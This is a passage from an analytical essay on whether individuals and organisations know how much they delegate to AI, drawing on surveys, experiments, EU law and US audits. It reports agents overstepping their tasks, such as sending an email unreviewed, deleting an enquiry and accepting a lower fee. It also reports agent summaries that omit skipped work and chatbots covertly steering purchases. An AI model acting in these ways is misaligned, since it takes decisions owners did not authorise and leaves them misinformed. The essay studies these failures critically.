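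| Paid €240 for a year of software | Renewed the software | The price and the length of the contract |
| Opened a letter from the tax office and did nothing | Everything else is up to date | She has a deadline next week |

A chronological log would contain most of this, but she would need 100 minutes to read it at 15 seconds an entry. A log sorted by consequence could start with payments, permanent deletions, messages to other people, changes to her calendar or subscriptions, and new access to her files. There are 50 of these actions, including the first five rows of the table, and she could read them in about 12 minutes. The 120 archived newsletters would come next, and the 230 searches and opened messages would come last.

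Software can do this first sorting without understanding the messages, because it needs only the type of action in each entry. Putting actions that affect other people near the top also fits the limited evidence about lasting damage. Tang and colleagues found only 11 episodes with damage that was hard to reverse, but five of them affected something outside the project and its computer environment, compared with about 3% of the easily reversed damage.

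The tax letter would still be near the bottom, because the agent only opened it. Sorting the log makes consequential actions easy to see, but it does little to reveal when a failure to act matters. To catch the letter, the system would need a separate list of unanswered messages that mention a deadline or ask for something.

If she has two minutes rather than 12, someone or something must choose the eight most important entries. If the agent chooses them, it will probably rank its deletion of the customer's enquiry low, because it wrongly classified the enquiry as junk. A second model might catch the mistake if it works from the original messages and from rules she has written, such as showing her every message that mentions a price.

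Mittal and colleagues recommend that the interface instead group actions by the goals the user set. This would help the translator see whether the agent had strayed from her request. But accepting the lower fee would appear under "inbox", beside 14 harmless replies, so sorting by consequence seems better for judging how much authority she has handed over.

### When a report makes its reader aware

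A person can learn from her agent's report how much she has delegated if the report is accurate and focuses on the choices that matter to her, and if she reads it. She or someone else also needs a record outside the agent's control, because otherwise she can't tell an accurate report from one that is convincing but false.

Researchers have studied accuracy more than the other requirements, and better training and automatic checking could improve it a great deal. An accurate report can still fail on selection, as most of the translator's reports did. The file reviews measured one kind of selection by checking whether agents mentioned the files they had skipped, and most agents did not. None of these studies measured whether agents mention the choices their owners would have wanted to make themselves.

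They did not measure how many owners read the reports either. Encouragingly, one participant in the survey by Mittal and colleagues began routinely reviewing the actual changes, instead of trusting the agent's summary, after an agent overstepped its task. But this participant could already read a list of code changes, and started checking only after something went wrong. An owner whose agent handles email or travel may not even have a readable log to check.

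The objection is therefore right that owners of agents need not remain ignorant the way users of feeds did. They can ask an agent what it did, and developers could give them reports that start with the most consequential choices and link each one to an independent record. But today's summaries are not good enough for us to assume that owners who read them know what they have delegated.

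## Whether talking to an assistant makes delegation visible

Unlike users of a feed, people who ask ChatGPT a question start the exchange themselves, and they can hardly miss that a machine wrote the reply. If most people come to use capable AI through conversations like this, their ignorance of feed algorithms may do little to predict their ignorance of what they delegate to AI. This objection does not depend on whether agents report honestly, because users know AI is involved when they ask it for something.

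*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% said they used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 24% used one every day. In August 2024 the figure for use was 33%, but Pew then asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and asked whether they had ever used one. It now asks everyone whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could have answered yes before but should answer no now, so the new wording may well hide some of the growth.

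People also call chatbots AI, though they often don't call other products AI. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, while virtual assistants and social media got 2% each. Voice assistants are less clear-cut. According to Semafor, most people in Gallup's survey recognised Siri and Alexa as AI, more than recognised weather apps or maps, but Maese stresses how many did not.

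The objection is therefore right that people, at least those who use chatbots, know the AI exists. It is less certain that they also know what the chatbot decides.

### Choices inside an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which washing machine to buy, and it recommends three. She knows that she asked an AI system, but she may not know that it assumed a household of four, put energy use ahead of price and didn't consider repairing her old machine. If she buys the first machine on the list, she will probably say that she chose it, which is true, but the chatbot had already narrowed several hundred machines to three.

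She can ask what it left out, but only if she suspects something is missing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice when a chatbot steers them. In the study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a large catalogue, to receive afterward. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

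The detection score in the table is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
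| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Everyone in the chatbot groups knew they were talking to a chatbot, but only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive one reported any bias. That chatbot raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by about 34 percentage points, compared with one that described the books neutrally. So even if everyone who noticed the bias was also swayed by it, at least about 12% of those who used the persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored book because of the persuasion without noticing the bias. The true share could be much higher.

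Warning people with "Sponsored" labels doubled the detection score, but the small fall in sponsored choices could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have connected the label with bias in what the chatbot wrote.

Participants were even worse at spotting promotion on the search page, but there was less to notice, because moving books up the page barely changed what people chose. The result therefore doesn't show that search pages hide influence better. Conversation seems to influence choices more, and although people notice promotion more often there, most still miss it.

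The researchers designed the steering themselves, so the experiment shows what a seller could do with a chatbot, not what chatbots usually do. The stakes were also tiny, since more than 60% of participants in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people reconsider, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. Many participants evidently did not mind the influence once they knew about it, but they could not have agreed to it beforehand. People may be more careful when choosing a mortgage, although they may also ask for more help.

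### Asking for decisions

People also bring chatbots decisions that matter far more to them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of them, including Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic or with people there. The researchers examined whether a conversation might disempower the user, which they defined as moving her towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically hers, or actions that do not fit her values.

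One of their examples is a person who cares about a forest that a building project would clear. She is short of time, so she has an assistant write her public comment on the plan. If the comment misstates her position, she has acted against her values, even though she understood the facts, knew what she cared about, and knew that AI had written the comment.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for each kind of harm. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might distort the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than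 one in 10,000 conversations.

These rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Severe cases are also so rare that a few wrong ratings can change their estimated rate a lot.

An average over all conversations also gives little information about personal decisions, because about 40% of the conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The share was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% in those about health.

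The researchers use the term "action distortion potential" for cases in which users hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values. Of the three kinds, this is the closest to delegation. They analysed 13,172 conversations in which it was moderate or severe, more than for either of the other kinds. In one group of conversations, people had Claude write their romantic messages, choose the emojis and decide how many hours to wait before sending, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. They asked "what should I say" and sent the text with few or no changes.

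Someone who asks an assistant to write a message knows that she is delegating that message, but she may not have noticed that the assistant now writes almost everything she says to her partner. Sharma and colleagues found people telling Claude that they could not think for themselves, so some heavy users do notice. But the study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show how much any one person delegates in a month, or whether she would guess the amount correctly.

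In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs up than average. This alone is poor evidence of ignorance, because a person who asks for a message and gets a good one has reason to be pleased. Sharma and colleagues also allow that people may simply like to defer.

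The ratings are more informative where the harm had apparently happened. Users who had taken on false beliefs still rated the conversation above average, and most still expressed those beliefs, as we would expect if they had not noticed. When users had acted against their values, ratings were well below average. But the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret, as when someone who had sent a message Claude had drafted said "it wasn't me", so low ratings are to be expected. Users who never regretted such a message, or never came back to say so, would not appear in that group.

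### Regret when the work was good

When an assistant can act, the user may learn of an action only after it has happened. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students gave the agent OpenClaw five tasks through a chat window. One was to write to a professor for clarification, and the agent sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 named this as the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email was adequate or good. The paper calls this reaction delegation regret, which means regretting that the agent went beyond what the user would have authorised, even though it made no error.

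The students rated the email task 3.70 out of 5 for success, the lowest of the five tasks, so some of their discomfort may have been about the email itself. At least one had told the agent to send it and still thought the agent should have waited for a review. That may not have been inconsistent, since people often say "write to her and tell her" and expect to see the letter before it goes out.

The students knew about the email, so their regret is evidence of a lack of consent rather than ignorance. The chat window had made them aware of the delegation, but too late for them to refuse it.

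In another task, closer to the kind of ignorance that concerns us, the agent planned a two-day schedule and, for at least some students, also saved it as a file in their folder. Eight of the 20 students wrote that this surprised them, and one complained that the agent had "failed to mention" the file. The other 12 may have expected the file, not cared about it, or never noticed it. This is a general problem with studying regret, because people can only regret actions they find out about.

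All 20 students had used ChatGPT, but this had not led them to treat an agent like OpenClaw as just another chatbot. After the session, 18 rated it as riskier than a normal chatbot. However, they had just watched it send an email without being asked, and a new user who had not seen this might be less wary.

### AI outside the conversation

Among American adults, 60% read the AI summaries that appear above search results and 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% read the summaries without using a chatbot. These people typed a query into a search engine and received an AI answer they had not asked for.

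In Pew's survey, another 10% were not sure whether they had ever read such a summary, whereas only 1% were unsure whether they owned a smart speaker. A device at home is easier to be sure about than a paragraph on a web page. Some of the 30% who said no may also have read summaries without recognizing them. Still, a summary is easier to check than a feed. A reader who stops at the summary lets the software decide which sources matter, but she can usually find the ordinary results just below it.

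Many household devices make decisions without any conversation. When Pew explained to people with thermostats that some models learn a home's heating patterns and adjust the temperature on their own, 13% said they had one and 4% did not know. The owner of such a thermostat delegates once, when she installs it, and it may then make several decisions a day for years. She will notice if the house is cold, but probably not if it is half a degree warmer than she would have chosen.

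Phones can make more personal choices. According to PhoneArena, a Samsung study lists call screening among the features people use without realising they run on AI. Like Gallup's survey, the study may only show which features people call AI. But screening software can affect which callers get through, and the phone's owner can't easily tell which calls she missed.

Many people already seem to know that AI is also used outside chatbots. In the Pew survey, 36% said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, but only 16% said they used chatbots that often. At least a fifth of adults were therefore counting something else, such as search summaries or smart speakers, though both figures are people's own impressions.

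Agents that work in the background combine the two arrangements. The owner assigns the task in a conversation, but most of the work happens outside it. She might write on Sunday, "Keep an eye on flights to Lisbon and book one if it gets cheap", and hear nothing until Thursday. In the meantime, the agent decides each day what counts as cheap, which airports are close enough and whether a dawn departure is acceptable. If approval is automated, it doesn't have to ask her about any of this.

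The agent may also pass parts of the job to other agents, as Claude Code can do without asking. The owner still sees one conversation with one assistant, so she has little reason to wonder how many systems are involved. As in the file reviews, the assistant's report may not mention work left undone.

When Pew asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind, fewer than 0.5% named agents. They could give only one answer, so many of the others may know that agents exist. But if people think of AI mainly as something that replies when they write to it, they may assume it does nothing the rest of the time.

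### Why counting requests stops working

Nobody has good evidence on how much delegation will still go through conversations in five years. Chat will probably remain a common way to give instructions, because typing or saying what one wants is easy. It is less likely to remain where most decisions happen, since people use agents to avoid discussing every step.

Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day can judge roughly how much she relies on it by how often she asks. The number of requests is a crude measure because it doesn't count the choices made within each answer, but it rises and falls with her use. With an agent, one request may lead to two decisions or two thousand, so remembering her requests tells her little about how much she has delegated. With a thermostat or a search summary, she may not have made a request at all.

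The table compares these forms of contact. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above, and researchers have measured very few of them directly.

| How a person uses the AI | Knows that it exists | Knows when it decides | Knows how much it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a chatbot for advice | Yes | Knows when it answers, but often misses the choices inside the answer | Roughly, from how often she asks |
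| Gives an agent a task in a chat window | Yes | Knows about the task and the actions it reports | Poorly, because one request covers many actions |
| Reads a summary above search results | Usually | Only if she notices that AI wrote it | Poorly |
| Owns a device with AI features | Often | Rarely | Hardly at all |
| Leaves an agent running in the background | Yes, when she sets it up | Only when it contacts her | Hardly at all |

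People using a chat window therefore know that they are using AI, and they usually know when they are asking it for something. They have a rough idea of how much they are delegating only while the AI does little more than answer.

Once the conversation stops, a person may forget even that the agent is making decisions for her. If she told it in March to decline meetings on Friday afternoons, she may have forgotten the instruction by September, and if it works well, nothing will remind her. She would then wonder why nobody invites her to anything on Fridays, much like the Facebook user who thought her friends had gone quiet.

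## Whether rising public attention will close the gap

People's ignorance of algorithms may be temporary. Many of the surveys that found it predate ChatGPT's release, and AI has rarely been out of the news since. If hearing about AI teaches people where software makes decisions, the owners of capable agents will know much more than Facebook users did in 2015, and evidence about those users will be a poor guide to what the owners know.

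Attention has certainly grown. It is less clear that people have learned much from it about their own dealings with software.

### How much people have heard

Pew has asked American adults five times how much they have heard or read about AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share answering "a lot" rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026. Pew has also asked people how often they think they interact with AI. Some figures in the last column are sums of rounded numbers, so they may be off by a percentage point.

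| Survey | Heard a lot about AI | Heard nothing at all | Think they interact with AI several times a day or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 15% | 27% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 10% | No figure |
| February 2024 | No figure | No figure | 22% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 6% | 27% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 5% | 31% |
| February 2026 | 48% | 3% | 36% |

Nearly all the growth in the first column came before the middle of 2025. Until then, the share had been rising by about eight percentage points a year. At that rate, it would have risen five or six points over the next eight months, but it rose only one, which is within the survey's margin of error.

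However, Pew changed the question in between. Earlier versions began by explaining that AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. The 2026 version left this out, which could have moved the answers in either direction. "A lot" is also relative. Someone who read one article a month about AI might have chosen "a lot" in 2022 but not in 2026, so people may be hearing more about AI even though the share who choose that answer has stopped rising.

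Much of the recent attention has gone to chatbots. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of people who had heard a lot about chatbots rose by 16 points, to 44%, twice the rise for AI in general. Chatbots were already the kind of AI that people were least likely to overlook.

The German figures start earlier and are more detailed. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned surveys in 2018, 2020 and 2022. *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz weiß und denkt* (Overdiek and Petersen, 2022) reports that the share of people who had heard the term "algorithm" rose from 72% to 79% and then to 81%. The share who said they knew at least roughly how algorithms work rose from 41% to 60%. The last survey interviewed 1,090 people in person. About half answered questions about algorithms, and the rest answered the same questions about artificial intelligence,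 a term that 88% of them had heard.

Germans also said they knew more about where organisations use algorithms. Between the 2018 and 2022 surveys, awareness rose for all 11 uses that both asked about, by an average of about ten percentage points. In 2022, 63% said they had known that software helps to select the news they see online.

These answers probably overstate what people knew. The interviewers listed only real uses and asked which ones respondents had known about, so a person could say yes to everything without being wrong. The 2019 German survey by Kozyreva and colleagues, which included decoys, found that only 44% associated AI with social media feeds. The 2018 question mentioned only algorithms, while the 2022 question also mentioned artificial intelligence. The more familiar term may therefore explain some of the ten-point rise, but probably not all of it, because people's reported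 knowledge of algorithms also rose.

Even with this generous question, only seven of the 17 uses on the 2022 list were known to a majority. Awareness grew most for uses that were already fairly well known in 2018. Few people knew about uses they do not encounter in daily life, such as estimating the risk that an offender will reoffend.

The series appears to end there. The project behind it ran from 2017 to 2022, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, and its last survey took place ten months before the release of ChatGPT. The surveys show how knowledge grew while attention to AI was rising slowly, but the pattern may have been different after 2022.

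### From hearing about AI to recognising it

A quiz that Pew gave to 11,004 American adults in December 2022 comes closer to measuring knowledge. Each of its six multiple-choice questions asked which of four products or services uses AI, and respondents could also answer "not sure" (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*). For example, 68% correctly chose a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep over a thermometer, a home COVID test and a device that measures oxygen in the blood.

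On the hardest question, only 51% of people knew that email spam filters use AI. Overall, 30% answered all six questions correctly and 31% answered no more than two.

People who had heard more about AI did much better. Of those who had heard a lot, 47% answered all six questions correctly, compared with 29% of those who had heard a little and 4% of those who had heard nothing. This is the best evidence that attention leads to knowledge. Many people have since moved into the groups that have heard more. If each group scored as well in 2026 as it did in 2022, this shift would raise the share of people with six correct answers from 30% to about 37%.

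That would be a modest gain from nearly doubling the share who have heard a lot about AI. Even if every American adult had heard a lot, the same method would give only 47%.

The estimate could be too low, because using chatbots may have taught people in all three groups what AI is. But it assumes that hearing about AI improved people's quiz scores, and education probably explains some of the difference. 53% of people with a postgraduate degree got everything right, compared with 14% of those with no education beyond high school, and educated people presumably also read more about AI. The newcomers of 2023 to 2026 may also have learned less than people who were already following the subject in 2022.

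Only a new survey could settle this, and Pew Research Center seems not to have run one. The online version of its quiz, *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*, still compares visitors' scores with the answers from December 2022.

Education also affected who learned from the growing attention in Germany. Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that the share of highly educated people who knew little or nothing about algorithms fell from 31% in 2018 to 17% in 2022. Among people with the least schooling, it fell by only seven points, to 68%. The first owners of AI agents are probably better educated than average, so early studies of them may overestimate what later owners will know.

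The quiz also has the same weakness as Gallup's finding that 64% of Americans did not report using AI, because both test whether people know which products count as AI. Someone who answered the spam question correctly may still not know how many messages her own filter caught last month, or whether one was from her landlord.

### Applying the knowledge to oneself

The last column of the Pew table shows the share of people who thought they interacted with AI several times a day, and for a long time it did not track the other columns. Between December 2022 and August 2024, the share who had heard a lot about AI grew by 14 points, but the last column was 27% at both dates, after a dip in between.

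The share has since risen to 36%, during a period when many more people were using chatbots. Respondents may be interacting with AI more often, or they may have become better at noticing it. We can't tell which from this question, because Pew asked for an impression and did not check it.

People who know which products use AI do not always count using those products as interacting with AI. Of those who answered all six quiz questions correctly, 25% said they interacted with AI less than several times a week. Yet all of them knew that spam filters, playlists and shopping recommendations can use AI, and most presumably had an email account. Some may have taken "interacting" to mean talking to AI or giving it instructions, in which case they had not overlooked anything. But a person who understands the word that way would also leave out most of the decisions that software makes about what she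 sees.

The German surveys suggest the same thing. While awareness of the 11 uses rose by about ten points, the share of people who thought algorithms had a strong or very strong influence on their own lives barely changed, from 27% in 2018 to 29% in 2022. The share who thought this of artificial intelligence was 14%. Overdiek commented in Bertelsmann Stiftung's press release *Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022) that knowledge was growing on the surface, but many people still found it hard to tell how their lives were changing.

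These respondents may have been right. People can know that software picks the advertisements they see and still reasonably believe that the advertisements have little effect on them. Nobody knows what share of Germans are strongly influenced by algorithms, so we cannot tell whether 29% is too low. But if people had been learning each year how much software decides for them, we would expect at least some of them to revise their view of its influence, and very few did.

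News coverage may be one reason. An analysis of German media by the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2021) found that reports about algorithms mostly dealt with economic matters such as progress and efficiency, and less often with publicly funded uses such as medicine and education. People who read these reports would learn that algorithms matter to companies, but might not learn that one had played a part in their own diagnosis.

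Better journalism would help only up to a point. People can learn from the news that a system exists and roughly what it does, but not how much they themselves have delegated to it, because no journalist has seen their accounts. For example, a newspaper can warn people that agents sometimes delete the wrong emails, but only the agent or its log can show users which of their emails are missing.

People can also form strong opinions about AI without any of this knowledge. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. When Pew asked which type of AI came to mind first, 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator* (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Someone who worries about a robot uprising is paying attention to AI but is no more likely to open their email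 agent's log.

Still, worried people may ask better questions. Someone who has read about agents deleting inboxes might try one on a small folder first. Public attention can also lead developers or legislators to make systems disclose what they decide, which could inform even people who never read the news.

### What disclosure has taught people

How well disclosure works depends on what it covers. A notice that a system uses AI makes people aware that the system exists, while regular figures about their own accounts could also show them how much the system decides.

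The Facebook study by Eslami and colleagues is a small precedent for giving people free access to such figures. Seven participants ran a page or group and so saw how many people their posts reached. All seven knew that the news feed was filtered, compared with eight of the other 33 (24%).

The 76-point difference is much too large to attribute to the figures alone, since these seven people were so few and perhaps unusually curious. But Facebook had not been trying to teach them about the filter. They repeatedly saw figures about their own posts, which gave them a reason to look and something to compare.

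The book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues is a better-controlled test of a notice. It used a warning and "Sponsored" labels similar to those that advertising rules in many countries require. These roughly doubled the average detection score, but only to about a third of the maximum.

These were favourable conditions for a notice, because the label was next to the book while the participant was choosing and the whole task took one sitting. An owner who reads a sentence when she first installs an agent would probably learn less from it about what the agent does eight months later.

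Neither case included a measure of whether people learned how much software decided, and neither disclosure resulted from a law on AI. The cases give some reason to expect that notices can inform people, but that a notice about one choice will not tell them much about the other choices software makes.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent attempt to make disclosure compulsory. This year the EU postponed many of the Act's rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray, which divides Article 50 of the Act into four transparency duties, notes in *You Talkin to Me?* that the amendment left most of them in place. In July the European Commission published guidance on these duties, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

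| Duty | Who learns something | What that person learns |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive AI | A person who deals directly with the system | That it is AI, unless this is obvious |
| Synthetic content | Anyone whose software can read the mark | That a machine produced the text, image, audio or video |
| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | A person exposed to the system | That the system is operating |
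| Deepfakes | The audience | That the material is artificial |

Most of these duties apply from 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems already on the market by then have until 2 December 2026 to mark the content they generate in machine-readable form. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* gives 2 February 2027 as the deadline for the one remaining requirement, that detection of these marks work across different systems.

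The duties also apply to providers based outside the EU that put an AI system on the EU market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An American developer that sells an agent in France therefore has to comply.

The duty on interactive AI is the most relevant to agents. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists AI agents, chatbots, voice assistants and humanoid robots as examples. The duty applies only if the system is intended to interact with people and does so directly. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, describes the same conditions. The duty does not cover simple automation that is not AI, such as a chat window with fixed answers.

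In the earlier example, the translator's agent accepted €900 for a job she had priced at €1,200. If the agent wrote to the customer itself, the customer may have had a right to know that a machine was writing. That right could change a good deal for decision subjects, since most of the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* did not disclose by default that they were AI. The disclosure duty doesn't help the translator, because she installed the agent and knows what it is. She could receive every notice that Article 50 requires and still not know about the lower fee.

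None of the four duties requires anyone to tell a person how many decisions an agent has made for her, what kinds of decisions they were, or whether the number is growing. Three of them concern the presence of a system or the origin of some content, and the fourth, on interactive AI, can be met before the agent has done any work. The duties address whether people know that a system exists and sometimes whether they know when it is being used. They don't cover whether people know how much it decides for them, which is the knowledge the argument about delegation depends on.

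Rising attention might even reduce the number of notices. Providers do not have to tell people that they are dealing with AI when this would be obvious to someone reasonably well informed and observant. As more people learn to recognise AI, regulators may consider its use obvious in more cases, and people who cannot yet recognise it would then lose notices they still need.

Applicants for jobs and loans will wait longer for the Act's other protections. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. People are least able to observe the kinds of decision made in these fields.

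A law aimed at the extent of delegation would look more like the rules for bank accounts. It could require an agent's provider to send the owner a monthly statement, taken from the action log, of payments, permanent deletions, messages sent and new permissions, with the previous month's totals for comparison. The owner would see these numbers without first having to suspect a problem. If her agent sent 40 messages in March and 400 in April, she would learn that it was doing much more for her, even if each message had seemed unremarkable at the time.

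Such a statement would miss the tax letter that the translator's agent opened and ignored, and some owners would delete it unread. But it would arrive only 12 times a year, whereas a permission prompt may appear 50 times in an afternoon, so people would have fewer chances to form the habit of dismissing it. Developers could test this now by sending statements to a random half of their users and asking all of them, a few months later, how much their agents had done.

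## Whether organisations know what they hand to AI

Firms and governments make many of the most consequential decisions about what to delegate to AI, and we can learn little about these decisions from surveys of individuals. An employer may let software rank thousands of applicants, and a tax authority may let it suggest whom to audit. Organisations seem better placed than individuals to know what they delegate, because they can order staff to report the tools they use, demand information from suppliers and pay auditors to check the answers. The translator who went on holiday, by contrast, had only her agent's report and a log she had no time to read.

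What an organisation knows depends on which of its members know and whom they tell. A clerk who pastes letters into a chatbot knows that AI drafts her replies, but the head of her department may not. For this question, an organisation knows what it delegates if the people who could change the arrangement can find out in time to change it. It can therefore be ignorant of a use of AI that several of its employees could explain.

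### How organisations lose track

Staff may use AI tools without telling their managers, perhaps because they expect a refusal or don't think the tool is worth mentioning. Suppliers may add AI to software or services that the organisation already buys. Even if every department knows which tools it uses, nobody will know the total unless someone adds them up.

The US tax authority, the IRS, pays a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had not been aware ID.me used AI to do this (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Purchasing staff explained that contracts specify the result the agency wants, not the technology, so a contract may never mention AI.

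Several IRS departments also had tools that did much the same job. At least six tools extracted data from paper tax forms, and five departments had acquired them from different suppliers. Officials in another department developed a tool to find possible audit issues in a particular form, and later learned that colleagues elsewhere had one for the same form. They said they might not have spent the time and money if they had known about the other tool sooner.

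Organisations can also lose knowledge when staff leave. The IRS cut its staff heavily in 2025, and its research unit lost 63 people who had worked at least part-time on AI. When the Treasury asked the unit to justify its contracts, officials struggled with some of the questions because the purchasing staff who knew the technical details had left. Individuals don't lose knowledge this way, although they may forget instructions they gave their agents.

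An individual chooses which agent to use, but in an organisation the person who has to answer for a system may not have chosen it. A manager who inherits software from a predecessor or a purchasing department is in much the same position as a Facebook user. Suppliers can also change how much a tool decides after the organisation has bought it. Anthropic's switch to automated approval in Claude Code, for example, covered team plans too, so a firm's programmers could start delegating more without anyone at the firm deciding that they should.

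It is hard to know how often staff in private firms use AI without telling anyone. Companies that sell monitoring software publish surveys on this, but alarming results help their sales. A better study would ask managers how many of their staff use AI and for what, then compare the answers with anonymous reports from the same staff or with the firm's network records. Independent comparisons like this are rare, if any exist. Employers' hiring software and governments' lists of their own AI systems provide less direct evidence, but outsiders have checked them.

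### What a missing notice can mean

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for racial and gender bias, publish the results and tell applicants that they use it. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice, including 11 that had posted both.

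The study doesn't show that the other employers were unaware of what their hiring software was doing. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool at all. It may never have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and kept the results private. It may send its notices by email, which the students couldn't have seen because they didn't submit applications. Or it may have put the documents somewhere hard to find, as at least two employers seem to have done, since the researchers learned of their audits only after writing to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law.

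In most of these cases the employer knows that it uses the tool. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. An audit that reveals bias could help someone sue the employer, and a lawsuit can cost much more than the city's fines. The low number of posted audits may therefore be due more to secrecy than to ignorance.

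Wright and colleagues' explanations don't include the possibility that an employer doesn't realise its recruitment software scores applicants. This could well happen, because most employers lease these tools from suppliers, and the IRS did not know what ID.me was using. But nobody can detect it by searching public websites, because an employer unaware of its tool looks the same there as one that has none.

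The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including people's. An employer therefore has to know how much the score affects its decisions to tell whether the rules apply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the rules did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but the researchers could not check.

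Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and the recruiters read from the top until they have enough good candidates, which happens after 200. The employer may sincerely believe that the score only helps its recruiters, who choose everyone they interview. But when the recruiters stopped reading, they rejected the other 1,800 applicants on the score alone, although no manager had decided to reject people by software.

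Some employers may prefer not to know what they hand to AI. Wright and colleagues describe deliberate ignorance, in which a firm avoids research that might expose it to legal risk. A firm may avoid asking a question because the answer would be evidence in court, whereas an individual who doesn't check her agent is usually just saving time.

The city does little to make employers ask. Enforcement relies on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The resulting report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A summary reposted by the local blog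 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the city had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones among the same companies. Some of the 17 may not be real violations, but the gap suggests that the city could have found much more by looking harder.

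### Official lists of AI systems

Governments have tried to find out what they delegate by keeping inventories of the AI systems their agencies use. US federal agencies must compile one every year and publish most of it. These inventories are better evidence than the missing notices because each agency has to ask its own staff which systems they use, and auditors sometimes check the answers.

The IRS listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. Much of the increase came from the agency discovering or reporting tools it already had. GAO found that the IRS had started 84 of the 126 since June 2022, so the other 42 were already under way when it reported 10. Measured by when work began, the number roughly tripled. The IRS was allowed to leave sensitive tools and some research out of the 2022 list, and the definition of AI has changed several times since, so not all the missing tools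 were unknown to the agency. Still, 43 tools that predated August 2022 were not added even to the internal inventory until 2023 or later. One tool, which looks for IRS computer users who might be a threat to the agency, took more than two and a half years to appear.

The 2025 list was incomplete too. It left out ID.me's use of AI, which GAO had pointed out, and several tools the IRS's criminal investigators used to gather information online. The people responsible for missing tools told GAO that they knew about the agency's rules for AI but not that the rules applied to tools supplied under contract. The criminal investigators also said they might have left theirs out to avoid revealing sensitive information to outsiders. The team in charge of AI across the agency had no record of these tools, although the investigators knew they were using them.

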